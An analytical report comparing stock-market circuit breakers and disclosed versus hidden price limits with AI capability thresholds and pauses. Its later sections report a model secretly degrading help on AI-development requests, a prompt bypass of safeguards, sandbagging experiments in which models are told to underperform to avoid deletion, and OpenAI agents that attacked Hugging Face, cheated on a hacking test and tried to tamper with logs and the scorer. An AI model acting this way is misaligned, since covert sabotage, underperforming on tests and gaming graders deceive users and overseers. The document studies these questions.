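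The length of the halt explains some of the disagreement. On Xetra, an interruption lasts two minutes plus a random extra period of up to 30 seconds, and traders can place orders in the auction while they wait, so they have little reason to panic. Being shut out until the next morning is much worse, and Xiang and Lu found a stronger pull towards the limit that closed the Chinese market for the day. The length of the halt may not fully explain that stronger pull, however, because traders approaching the 7% limit had already been through one halt and had only two percentage points left before the market closed.

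The first US circuit breaker to be triggered had a similar design. On October 27, 1997, trading stopped for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. after the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered the second halt and closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports a widespread belief that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the threat of closure may have added to the selling. Jian and colleagues note that Goldstein and Kavajecz's (2004) study of New York trading that month also fits a magnet effect. In 2020, by contrast, the second US threshold was six percentage points below the first, and reaching it would not have closed the market for the day.

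But length cannot explain why researchers disagree about the US, because the futures data and the March 2020 data come from the same market under the same rules.

Alternatively, the Chinese limit may have been too tight for such a volatile market, as Chen has argued. The figures in Jian and colleagues' study allow a rough estimate of how likely the market was to reach it. In the two weeks before the rule took effect, one-minute returns on CSI 300 futures had a standard deviation of 0.077%, or about 1.3% over a 270-minute trading day. If prices followed a random walk, the chance of a 5% fall during the day would then be less than one in 10,000. While the breaker was in force, the standard deviation was 0.181% a minute, or about 3% a day, which raises the chance to about 9%. These estimates ignore overnight moves, and real markets crash more often than a random walk would. Nor can anyone tell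 how much of the extra volatility the breaker itself caused. Even so, the limit was much easier to reach in January than it had looked in December, and after a 45% fall the previous summer the regulator had reason to expect that.

Although the US limit looks much wider, it was tight for the conditions by March 2020. The S&P 500 had fallen 7% below its previous close on only 16 days since 1962. But its average daily move rose from 0.7% in the first three weeks of February to 3.3% in the first week of March, so the 7% limit was only about two typical days' moves away. If a tight limit were enough to start a rush, there should have been clear signs of one on March 18.

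It may also matter whether a halt covers one stock or the whole market. Someone who cannot sell one company's shares can sell something similar or use another product to reduce the risk, which is much harder when the whole market closes. This difference fits the contrast between Clapham's results and China's, but research on price limits for single stocks and futures is too mixed for it to be the full explanation. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) lists studies that found a magnet effect at both the upper and lower limits, studies that found the opposite, and one that found a magnet effect at the upper limit and a calming effect at the lower one. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a calming effect in China, even though China's market-wide breaker is the standard example of a magnet effect.

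The studies probably disagree partly because they used different methods. Chen and colleagues compared moments when the market was near a threshold with moments when it was far away, across seven years. Most of the near moments are bound to fall on turbulent days, which exaggerates any magnet effect. Clapham and the World Federation of Exchanges studied trading just before actual halts. This avoids comparing turbulent days with calm ones, but it leaves out the times when a price neared the limit and recovered, and a magnet effect is partly a claim about how often that happens. Both sets of findings could be accurate if the US market was more volatile near its limit, mostly because of the news, while traders became more cautious in the last minutes before a halt.

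### Whether trading moves elsewhere

Clapham, Gomber and Panz, in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, tested whether traders move to other exchanges when one exchange halts a stock. They examined 2,337 volatility interruptions on Xetra between January 2011 and September 2015 in the shares of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. Three rival venues could keep trading the shares during these interruptions, but trading there almost stopped, and volatility did not spread to them. High-frequency firms seem to have been a large part of the reason. They rely on Xetra for a price signal and to offset the positions they take elsewhere, so trading without it was too risky. Other traders either waited or joined Xetra's auction.

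By contrast, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2011), cited by Clapham and colleagues, found that when the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of a stock, trading in it rose on other venues, at much higher cost and with much larger price swings. Moise (2023) found that halts in individual US stocks during the COVID-19 crisis interfered with trading and fragmented the market. The German halts lasted about two minutes and included an auction, so traders had less to gain by trading elsewhere.

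A market-wide circuit breaker is supposed to leave traders no other market to trade in. In March 2020 it halted more than 9,000 securities and the options based on them. But E-mini futures kept trading for about a minute after each halt, because the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to stop them manually after hearing of the halt on a conference call. Roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in those minutes.

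### What the record supports

Knowing where a fixed limit is does not by itself make traders rush to trade before the market reaches it. Clapham found no rush in thousands of European interruptions. On March 18, 2020, traders in New York had more than two hours to see a halt coming, and there was no obvious rush to sell. The case for a magnet effect is strongest where an ordinary bad day could trigger one limit and a second limit just beyond it closed the market, as in China in January 2016 and New York in October 1997. US exchanges responded in 1998 by moving the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%.

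The measured effect was modest even in China. Futures prices jumped more often near the 5% limit, but they were no more likely to fall from one minute to the next. The regulator's more basic mistake was setting a limit that the market could hit twice in a week and putting the next limit too close to it.

Even a well-calibrated breaker may not be enough in a severe crisis. In the theoretical part of their paper, Hu and Ming found that a breaker reduces volatility after a mild shock but increases it after a severe one. If that is right, a breaker does the most harm in the crashes that regulators most want it to stop. The US record offers only limited support for this finding. The March 2020 shock was severe, but volatility subsided fairly soon after each reopening.

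Fixed limits also have a drawback when nobody tries to beat them. Winkelmann (2025) found that when economic news set off a halt in E-mini futures, prices took longer to adjust and then tended to overshoot the level that the news justified, apparently because traders treated the halt as further news. A halt shows traders that the price has crossed a line, which they may take as a sign that things are worse than the original news suggested. A 2026 version of the work, *Breaking news*, weighs this drawback against the appeal of simple and transparent rules.

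## Whether to publish, hide or randomise the threshold

If some traders rush because they know where a limit is, an exchange could withhold that information without using a learned detector. It could keep the limit secret, as Xetra did, draw it at random, or let an official decide when to halt trading.

A company could also publish a learned detector by releasing the classifier that stops its AI agents, along with the score at which it fires. Outsiders could then run the classifier on any example and check the company's claims about it. They still couldn't read it the way they read a rule such as "7% below yesterday's close", because it would be a huge set of numbers with no reasons attached. Anyone who wanted to get past it could also practise on a copy.

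### The case for leaving it to an official

Subrahmanyam (1995), in *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade*, compared automatic breakers with halts that officials order at their discretion. His later review for the UK government explains that a steep price fall can have two causes. Buyers may have disappeared for a while, so that even modest orders move the price a long way. A halt then protects investors who can't watch the market all day. Or the asset may be worth less, in which case a halt only delays investors from learning that. A price trigger responds to both in the same way, whereas an official can look at the orders and the news and halt trading only in the first case.

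An official can also allow for differences in volatility between markets and from one year to the next. Because traders can't tell exactly when the official will act, they have less reason to sell early than they would if prices were nearing a known threshold. Subrahmanyam suggests using this power rarely and mainly as a deterrent, since the possibility of a halt would encourage firms to design their trading algorithms more carefully.

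The argument about information is stronger than the one about randomness. Traders can learn an official's habits. A trader who thinks a halt could come anywhere between a 5% and a 9% fall might also sell at 4% to be safe, which would start the rush to sell earlier and spread it out.

Subrahmanyam concedes that investors, especially ordinary investors who don't know the regulations well, may distrust a market if they fear that officials could use their discretion to stop trading arbitrarily. He accepts that an automatic breaker may reassure them more, provided that it uses percentages instead of index points and applies across markets.

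The evidence he reviews doesn't show that officials made good use of their extra information. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts in individual New York stocks with similar price moves in the same stocks without a halt. Trading volume was higher for three days after the halts, and volatility was higher for one. In Montreal, volatility and trading also rose around halts and took two days to settle. But officials tend to halt a stock when important news is coming, and such news would unsettle trading anyway, so these comparisons can't cleanly separate the effect of the halt from the effect of the news.

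### Hidden limits in Frankfurt, published limits in Madrid

*Managing Excess Volatility* (2017), by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of secret and published limits. It covers volatility interruptions in leading German shares on Xetra, which did not disclose its limits, and in leading Spanish shares on the Madrid exchange, which did. To test whether the halts calmed the market, it measures how much prices varied in the minutes before and after each interruption. Clapham's earlier study, which found no rush towards the limits, looked at the approach to a halt.

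Volatility fell after interruptions on both exchanges. After the researchers allowed for other differences, disclosure had no statistically significant effect on how much volatility fell or how easily people could trade afterwards. But the exchanges differed in several other ways.

| | Xetra | Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Secret | Published |
| Permitted move from the last auction price | About 3% for most interruptions (estimated) | Usually 4% to 10% |
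| How the exchange set the limits | Stock by stock, from past volatility | By category |
| Length of interruption | 2 minutes, plus up to 30 seconds | 5 minutes, plus up to 30 seconds |
| Possible extension | Yes | No |
| Interruptions studied | 2,337 | 934 |
| Fall in volatility over 15 minutes | 23% | 20% |

Every secret limit in the sample was in Frankfurt and every published one was in Madrid, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of disclosure from other differences between the two exchanges. Clapham and colleagues acknowledge this, although they included the differences they could observe in their model. Spanish shares were also harder to trade, with a gap between the best buying and selling prices about three times as wide as in Germany.

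The result is also imprecise. Over 15 minutes, the estimated effect favoured disclosure and was roughly as large as the average fall in volatility on Xetra, but its margin of error was even larger. Over five minutes, the estimate was close to zero. The study found no measurable difference, but it can't rule out a sizeable one.

Clapham and colleagues suggest that secrecy may have made no difference because the limits weren't very secret. They estimated Xetra's limits by finding how far each share had moved from its last auction price in the 15 minutes before an interruption. When they tested this method on Madrid's published limits, it came within a quarter of a percentage point more than 81% of the time. Professional traders had the same kind of data and a strong reason to use it.

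Exchanges that hide their limits usually say they do so to prevent manipulation, including attempts to trigger an interruption. If professionals can work out the limits anyway, the people who don't know them are mostly ordinary investors, and publishing the limits would make the market fairer to them.

How long a limit stays secret probably depends on how often it fires. Half of the German shares in the sample had at least 55 interruptions in less than five years, which gave traders plenty of examples to learn from. The US market-wide breaker fires so rarely that traders would have had far fewer examples if its thresholds had been secret.

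Neither exchange relied on a fixed rule alone. Xetra could widen its limits at its discretion by declaring a "fast market", and it told traders when it did. Madrid reserved the right to change a published limit for one share or the whole market. An exchange can therefore tell traders which rule currently applies without promising to keep it.

### What European regulators decided to disclose

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, had to decide how much exchanges should reveal about their circuit breakers when it drafted new standards for them. Under the draft in its *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025), an exchange would publish a general description of its breakers, with examples of what triggers them and an explanation of what happens next. It would also publish the minimum length of a halt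 and information about the reference price it uses to measure price moves.

The list doesn't include the price move that triggers a halt, though exchanges would have to publish the boundaries of their price collars, a form of price limit. The report gives no reason for the difference, but a trader needs to know a collar's boundaries to place an order the exchange will accept.

ESMA had proposed that exchanges also publish information at least once a year about when their breakers had fired. Several exchanges and other respondents objected that people might misread the details and lose confidence in the market, and some warned that the details could help manipulators. ESMA dropped the requirement. Exchanges would instead report to their national regulator every year on how they design and calibrate their breakers, and could choose to describe the main events that triggered them. They would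 also have to keep records of their methods and be able to justify their thresholds, so a regulator could check a limit that traders had never seen.

These standards do not appear to be in force. ESMA sent them to the European Commission in April 2025 as part of a larger package. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026) reports that another part of the package, which deals with a cap on certain trading volumes, became law in 2026. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the Commission decided in October 2025 not to adopt a set of detailed financial rules until after October 1, 2027, and the circuit-breaker standards may be among them. ESMA's older rules and guidelines remain in place until the new standards apply.

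Even a single exchange may treat its products differently. Deutsche Börse's *T7 Trading parameters* (2024) lists seven classes of limits for exchange-traded funds and similar products on Xetra. Depending on the class, the price may move 1% to 10% from the static reference price, and anyone can look up a fund's class.

### When hiding a rule backfires

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory about people who alter the features a rule measures in order to get the decision they want. In the standard model, from *Strategic Classification* by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), an institution announces its rule and people then decide whether gaming it is worthwhile. The institution anticipates this when choosing the rule.

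Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true credit score of at least 60. A loan is worth $1,050 to each applicant, and she can raise her score by a point for $100 through tricks that don't make her more likely to repay, so nobody will buy more than ten points. If the bank announces a cut-off of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets a loan. If it announces 70, only applicants with a true score of 60 or more will reach it. The bank then lends to exactly the people it wanted, but those with true scores below 70 waste up to $1,000 each.

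Now suppose the bank keeps the cut-off of 70 secret. An applicant with a score of 62 hears that 65 is enough, buys three points and doesn't get the loan. Another with the same score thinks she needs 80 and doesn't try. The bank wanted to lend to both. Secrecy increases the bank's mistakes when the cut-off already allows for gaming. It could reduce them if the bank had set the cut-off at 60 without allowing for gaming, because some applicants in the fifties would guess wrong and fail to reach it.

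*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity". It gives conditions under which hiding the rule increases error, so the institution does better to publish it.

The bank could also decide loans by a lottery with published odds. The chance of a loan might rise by five percentage points for each point of credit score, from zero at 50 to certainty at 70. An extra point would then be worth $52.50 to an applicant on average but cost $100, so nobody would buy any. The drawback is that the bank would turn away half of the applicants who score 60 and lend to a quarter of those who score 55.

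Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, showed that an institution needs some randomness to get the best result if it also counts the money that qualified people waste on gaming. In many cases, nobody games under the best rule. But they found that such a rule is unstable, because once applicants stop gaming, their scores are no longer inflated, and the bank would do better to drop the lottery and lend to everyone above 60. If applicants expect that, they will start gaming again.

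The same reasoning applies to a halt trigger, except that a developer usually wants to stay below the threshold instead of above it. A regulator that expects developers to understate some quantity by a tenth can publish a limit that is a tenth lower. This only works if the regulator can roughly estimate how much gaming to expect. It may not be able to do so for a new AI system, which makes secrecy or randomness more attractive than in the bank example.

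### What AI developers and outsiders gain from a published threshold

Most people who want to check an AI developer's conduct work outside the company. If the company publishes both its threshold and its test results, they can see when a model has crossed the threshold and ask whether work stopped. If the threshold is secret, the company can say that the model never reached it, and outsiders cannot disprove this. An arrangement like ESMA's, in which a regulator sees more than the public, would partly solve this problem, but only for people who trust the regulator.

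A published threshold also gives developers time to prepare, which they can do without gaming the threshold. A company that expects its next model to need stricter security can start that work months ahead. The if-then commitments that Karnofsky described depend on developers having this time. Acting early may make a pause unnecessary, unlike in markets, where traders who act ahead of a halt can trigger it.

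Publishing also makes it harder to back out of a promise. Subrahmanyam's 1995 paper cites Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977), which explains why a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by binding itself to a rule. One example is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government may say it won't pay for flood defences there, but people build anyway because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do.

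A developer that promises to pause at a certain capability faces a similar temptation. By the time its model reaches that capability, the company has paid for the training and a rival may be close behind, so carrying on can look like the better choice. If staff and competitors expect the company to carry on, few of them will prepare for a pause. Publishing the threshold lets everyone see when the company breaks its promise and gives contracts and laws something to refer to, although it doesn't remove the temptation.

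Secrecy is easier to defend for a monitor that watches a running system, because the system might use a description of the monitor to evade it. But even a secret monitor reveals something about its limits each time it blocks an action, which may happen many times a day. AI agents may also look for such rules. According to an investigation quoted in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have acted mainly to understand how their test was scored.

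Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a hidden trigger. Willison (2026) describes a policy, easy to miss in the document that accompanied the model, of identifying "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and making the model's help less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the day after the release that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

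The company had disclosed the policy but did not tell users when it applied. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or held back on purpose, and might also doubt answers the safeguard had never affected. A visible refusal reveals more to someone trying to get around the limit, but it lets everyone else trust the remaining answers.

### An order with no published trigger

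The same week, Anthropic received a halt order that nobody could have predicted from a published rule. On June 12, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department told it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

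The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect that day. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it withdrew both models from everyone.

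The government cited national security and a demonstrated way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get past the safeguards. But the letter to Anthropic gave no details, and Perez notes that the government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis.

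Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Subrahmanyam's argument about information partly supports the government. A threshold written months earlier would probably not have mentioned this bypass, and officials who learned of it could act at once. They may also have had good reason not to describe it in public. But that doesn't explain why they gave Anthropic so little detail in private, or why they published no general standard.

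Without a standard, the two sides had no agreed way to settle their disagreement. A published rule might have allowed a suspension only when a bypass gave users dangerous help unavailable from any other public model. Anthropic's point about comparable models would then have settled the dispute if true, and the government could have tested it. Without such a rule, the company could be right on every technical point and still have no grounds to expect the order to be lifted.

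The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Customers had been without the models for almost three weeks, with no published condition from which to predict when access would return.

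Other developers also had little to base their plans on. An executive order signed a week before the directive had declined to authorise any mandatory approval of new models before release, so a company that relied on published policy would not have expected the government to step in. Yet later that month OpenAI protested but delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

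## How developers and AI systems can game a known trigger

The suspension of Fable 5 left Anthropic guessing because the government had published no rule. But when a rule is published, the people it governs can plan around it. A developer that expects a halt can hurry to finish its work first, keep the measured quantity just below the threshold, or change the threshold. An AI model has fewer options, but it can do badly on a test on purpose if it can tell what the test is for.

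### Whether the magnet effect carries over

Traders rush to trade before a circuit breaker halts the market when four conditions hold: they know the price limit, they expect to lose from a halt, they have time to act, and their trades move the price closer to the limit. The table applies these conditions to AI.

| Condition | Developer with a capability threshold | Model taking a capability test |
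|---|---|---|
| Knows the trigger | Yes, and usually wrote it | Sometimes, from its instructions, its training data or the internet |
| Loses by a halt | Time, money and perhaps a lead over rivals | Unclear, though a prompt can give it a goal that a halt would frustrate |
| Has time to act | Weeks or months | Only while the test lasts |
| Moves the measured quantity towards the limit | Usually moves it away | Moves it away |

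Developers have an incentive to avoid triggering safety restrictions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone adds about a fifth to the computing needed for the monitored work.

The bottom row matters most. Frightened traders make a halt more likely by selling, but a developer that fears a pause wants its model to score lower on the test, which makes a halt less likely, much as Subrahmanyam's informed traders held back to avoid a closure. For a single company with its own threshold, the main danger is therefore a miss, in which a dangerous model scores below that threshold.

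A rush becomes more likely when one company's results can halt another's work, as they would under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. A company that expects a rival to cross the threshold in March would have a reason to finish its own training run in February, and that haste would bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Each company, like a small investor in Chen and colleagues' model, would gain nothing by waiting. The pauses of 2026 don't test this prediction, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped their own work in response to their own models.

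### Staying just below a limit

Training compute is a good place to look for developers who stay below a limit, because it is a single number and some laws set a threshold for it. The EU's AI Act, for example, set one at 10²⁵ computing operations. If developers were avoiding that figure, there would be unusually many training runs just below it and unusually few just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and use it to study how people respond to tax thresholds. Suppose the general trend predicts 20 models between half the limit and the limit, and another 20 between the limit and double the limit. If the actual numbers were 32 and 8, developers would probably have kept about 12 models below the limit to avoid crossing it.

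Clustering just below a compute threshold would be difficult to measure for AI models. Developers often keep their compute figures private, so outsiders have to estimate them, and an error of a factor of two could easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Companies that use similar numbers of similar chips might also produce a cluster by coincidence. The worry in Schuett and colleagues' survey that developers can game a compute threshold is a reasonable prediction from the incentives, but it is weaker evidence than a measured cluster would be.

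A developer can also stay below a threshold through the way it measures and describes its progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further. In the policy's illustration, a year of ordinary progress multiplies "effective scale", which combines extra compute with better algorithms, by 9, so two years of progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

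In August 2026 Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of the same document and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's illustration, that factor would multiply effective scale by 9^1.97, or about 76, compared with 81 at the threshold. No one can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 76 from 81.

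In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in the private version of its report, also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, although the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

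This is not evidence that Anthropic slowed its research to stay under the line. But when an uncertain estimate falls this close to a threshold, wording can decide which side the public thinks it is on. Outsiders can't easily check that wording, and a published threshold is of limited use to them if the measurement stays private. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

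### Anthropic's changes to its own thresholds

AI developers write their own thresholds and can rewrite them, whereas traders can't change a circuit breaker's limit. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, with a log of what changed. Some of the revisions made a halt or a stricter safeguard less likely, or allowed it to come later.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
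|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently prompts more testing and preparation, but no longer brings stricter safeguards automatically | The level it had first chosen didn't justify those safeguards |
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval forced teams to rush |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
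| May 2025 | Security at the level called ASL-3 no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risks in question |
| February 2026 | The promise to hold back until safeguards are ready depends on what competitors do | If careful developers pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
| July 2026 | The AI research threshold isn't met if AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

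The table leaves out revisions that made policies stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in March 2025, and in 2026 introduced regular risk reports with outside reviewers.

The largest change came in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the older policy as a set of capability levels with required safeguards, backed by a commitment to pause. The new policy promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong case for safety or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Anthropic may still pause in other situations but hasn't promised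 to.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. The condition also weakens the rule even if everyone is honest, because a rival can end Anthropic's obligation to wait by catching up.

One reading of this history is that the early rules were poor and the company learned from using them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished its evaluations three days late, and says the delay improved them. A rule that penalises better testing probably needed changing. The July 2026 revision also dealt with a real ambiguity. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it, so progress continues at its old speed. AI would be making a large difference without progress speeding up, and the original wording didn't settle whether that should count.

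The other reading is that Anthropic changed its rules as its models approached the thresholds. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out that its models had reached its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The rewritten policy followed two weeks later. The July revision took effect on July 8, one week before the date by which METR thinks the threshold may have been crossed.

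The timing fits both readings, so it can't settle which is right. As Karnofsky pointed out, vagueness in a threshold does little harm until a model gets close, so honest revisions will also tend to come late. What a company does under its revised rule is better evidence. On November 6, Cotra (2026) used METR's public findings to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A company that only wanted to avoid the threshold would have had little reason to count models it hadn't built yet.

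But declaring the threshold met also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the older policy. It now leads to a list of plans, such as ambitious security research and keeping records of all critical development work for AI to examine, and to a delay only if the conditions about competitors hold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's website. A developer has less reason to stay below a threshold when crossing it no longer means stopping. Removing the halt may therefore have made Anthropic's reporting more candid, while also removing most of the threshold's original purpose.

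### OpenAI's changes to its framework

OpenAI has loosened its rules once and is now rewriting them. Until April 2025, it promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), the revised Preparedness Framework allowed the company to consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

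In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the existing framework, which mostly dates from 2023. The announcement describes a new framework that would cover training as well as release and bring monitoring, alignment and security together. It doesn't specify whether the Critical level itself will change.

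An outdated rule is a fairly strong explanation here. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, and the damage happened during a test. A framework built largely around whether a product is safe to release was bound to fit that case badly. OpenAI also applied the existing Critical level to Astra before it was sure the model had reached it, which is the opposite of what a company trying to stay below that level would do.

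The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* takes a more suspicious view, noting that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, a month before announcing the rewrite. Until the new version exists, outsiders know that the old thresholds will be replaced, but not with what. OpenAI says it intends to involve external organisations, which would help if they can object in public before the text is final.

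OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 changed their rules to take competitors' actions into account. A pause by one company may achieve little if others carry on, but the change also makes each company's restraint depend partly on its own judgement of what its rivals are doing.

US regulators have revised the stock market's circuit breaker several times without attracting the same suspicion, partly because they weren't trading, whereas AI developers revise rules that govern themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive rejects a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Companies could still lobby to change a legislated limit, but they couldn't change it by publishing a new version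 of their own policy.

### Models that do badly on purpose

A capability threshold relies on the model trying its best on the test. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) points out that rules based on evaluations may systematically underestimate what models can do if they sandbag.

Researchers study this by giving a model a reason to score low and comparing its answers with those it gives otherwise. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) used multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In one condition, the model answered and explained its choice. In the other, the researchers told it that developers would delete it instead of deploying it if it showed advanced knowledge, and invited it to answer incorrectly. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the threat as a cause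 of its answer. A low score is much less misleading to overseers if the written reasoning reveals why the model scored low.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a more elaborate story. In the instructions, the researchers give the model the goal of helping as many users as possible. They tell it that if it scores high on a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer will modify it so that it can no longer pursue that goal, and that it should therefore underperform without being noticed. The researchers count a question as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and another AI model, after reading the full reasoning, judges that the mistake was deliberate. They need the second check because the model might not have known the answer.

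These designs show whether a model will underperform when its instructions supply the motive and suggest the response. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would do so unprompted, and a test of dangerous capabilities wouldn't normally include such instructions. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites earlier work in which some models underperformed strategically as part of spontaneous scheming. But a developer can't expect the same rate of sandbagging in its own evaluations as in these prompted experiments.

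How easily a model underperforms on purpose also seems to depend on the task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that cues about the consequences of a test could lead models to underperform without being specially trained to deceive. On programming tasks, however, models stated in their reasoning that they intended to do badly and then wrote correct code. The paper suggests that having to produce a working program protects against underperformance. If that holds for longer and harder tasks, cybersecurity thresholds would be harder to game this way, because they depend on whether a model can produce a working attack, and multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge would deserve less trust.

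One proposed way to detect sandbagging comes from clinical psychology. Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss can use a multiple-choice test. Someone who doesn't know the answers will do about as well as chance, so anyone who does much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gets 25 right on average, and a score of 12 or lower would happen by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

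*Below-Chance Blindness* tried this idea on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the psychologists' signal didn't appear. A test for suspiciously bad scores would also miss a model that aims just under a demanding capability threshold, because its score would normally be far above chance. An evaluator also can't rely on one successful trial of a detector, since *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) found that a detector can do well against one kind of sandbagging model and miss another.

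### Recognising a test

To behave differently during a test, a model must first detect that it is being tested. In experiments, researchers usually tell it. Outside the laboratory, it may recognise a test from the format, an artificial situation, or a question it has seen before.

Anthropic treats this as an open problem. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but acknowledges that they might be stronger, and aware of being tested more often, than the company believes. Anthropic also acknowledges in its scaling policy that AI may become better able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a research area but sets no separate threshold for it.

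A model that recognises a test might work harder because it expects to be graded, so its score won't necessarily fall. This would be fairly harmless for a capability threshold, because the result would be closer to what the model can do. It could be serious for a behavioural trigger, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would give its developer false confidence about the rest of its work. Developers therefore need to know what a model does after it recognises a test, not just how often it recognises one.

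### Agents that guessed the wrong grading rule

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how a model can respond to a rule it can't see. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. Nobody had told them how OpenAI would grade the test.

After gaining internet access, some agents read the published paper and code for the test. The published grader checks that the flag is correct and that the agent found it through the intended flaw. Most of the agents already had the correct flag because they had cheated, and they concluded that it wouldn't be enough. But OpenAI's own grader didn't check how an agent had found the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents were still trying to exploit Hugging Face days after they had found the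 correct flag, and their scores didn't improve.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that he and two METR researchers found that within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the test. The agents then coordinated for several days on ways to make the scorer accept it, including trying to tamper with logs.

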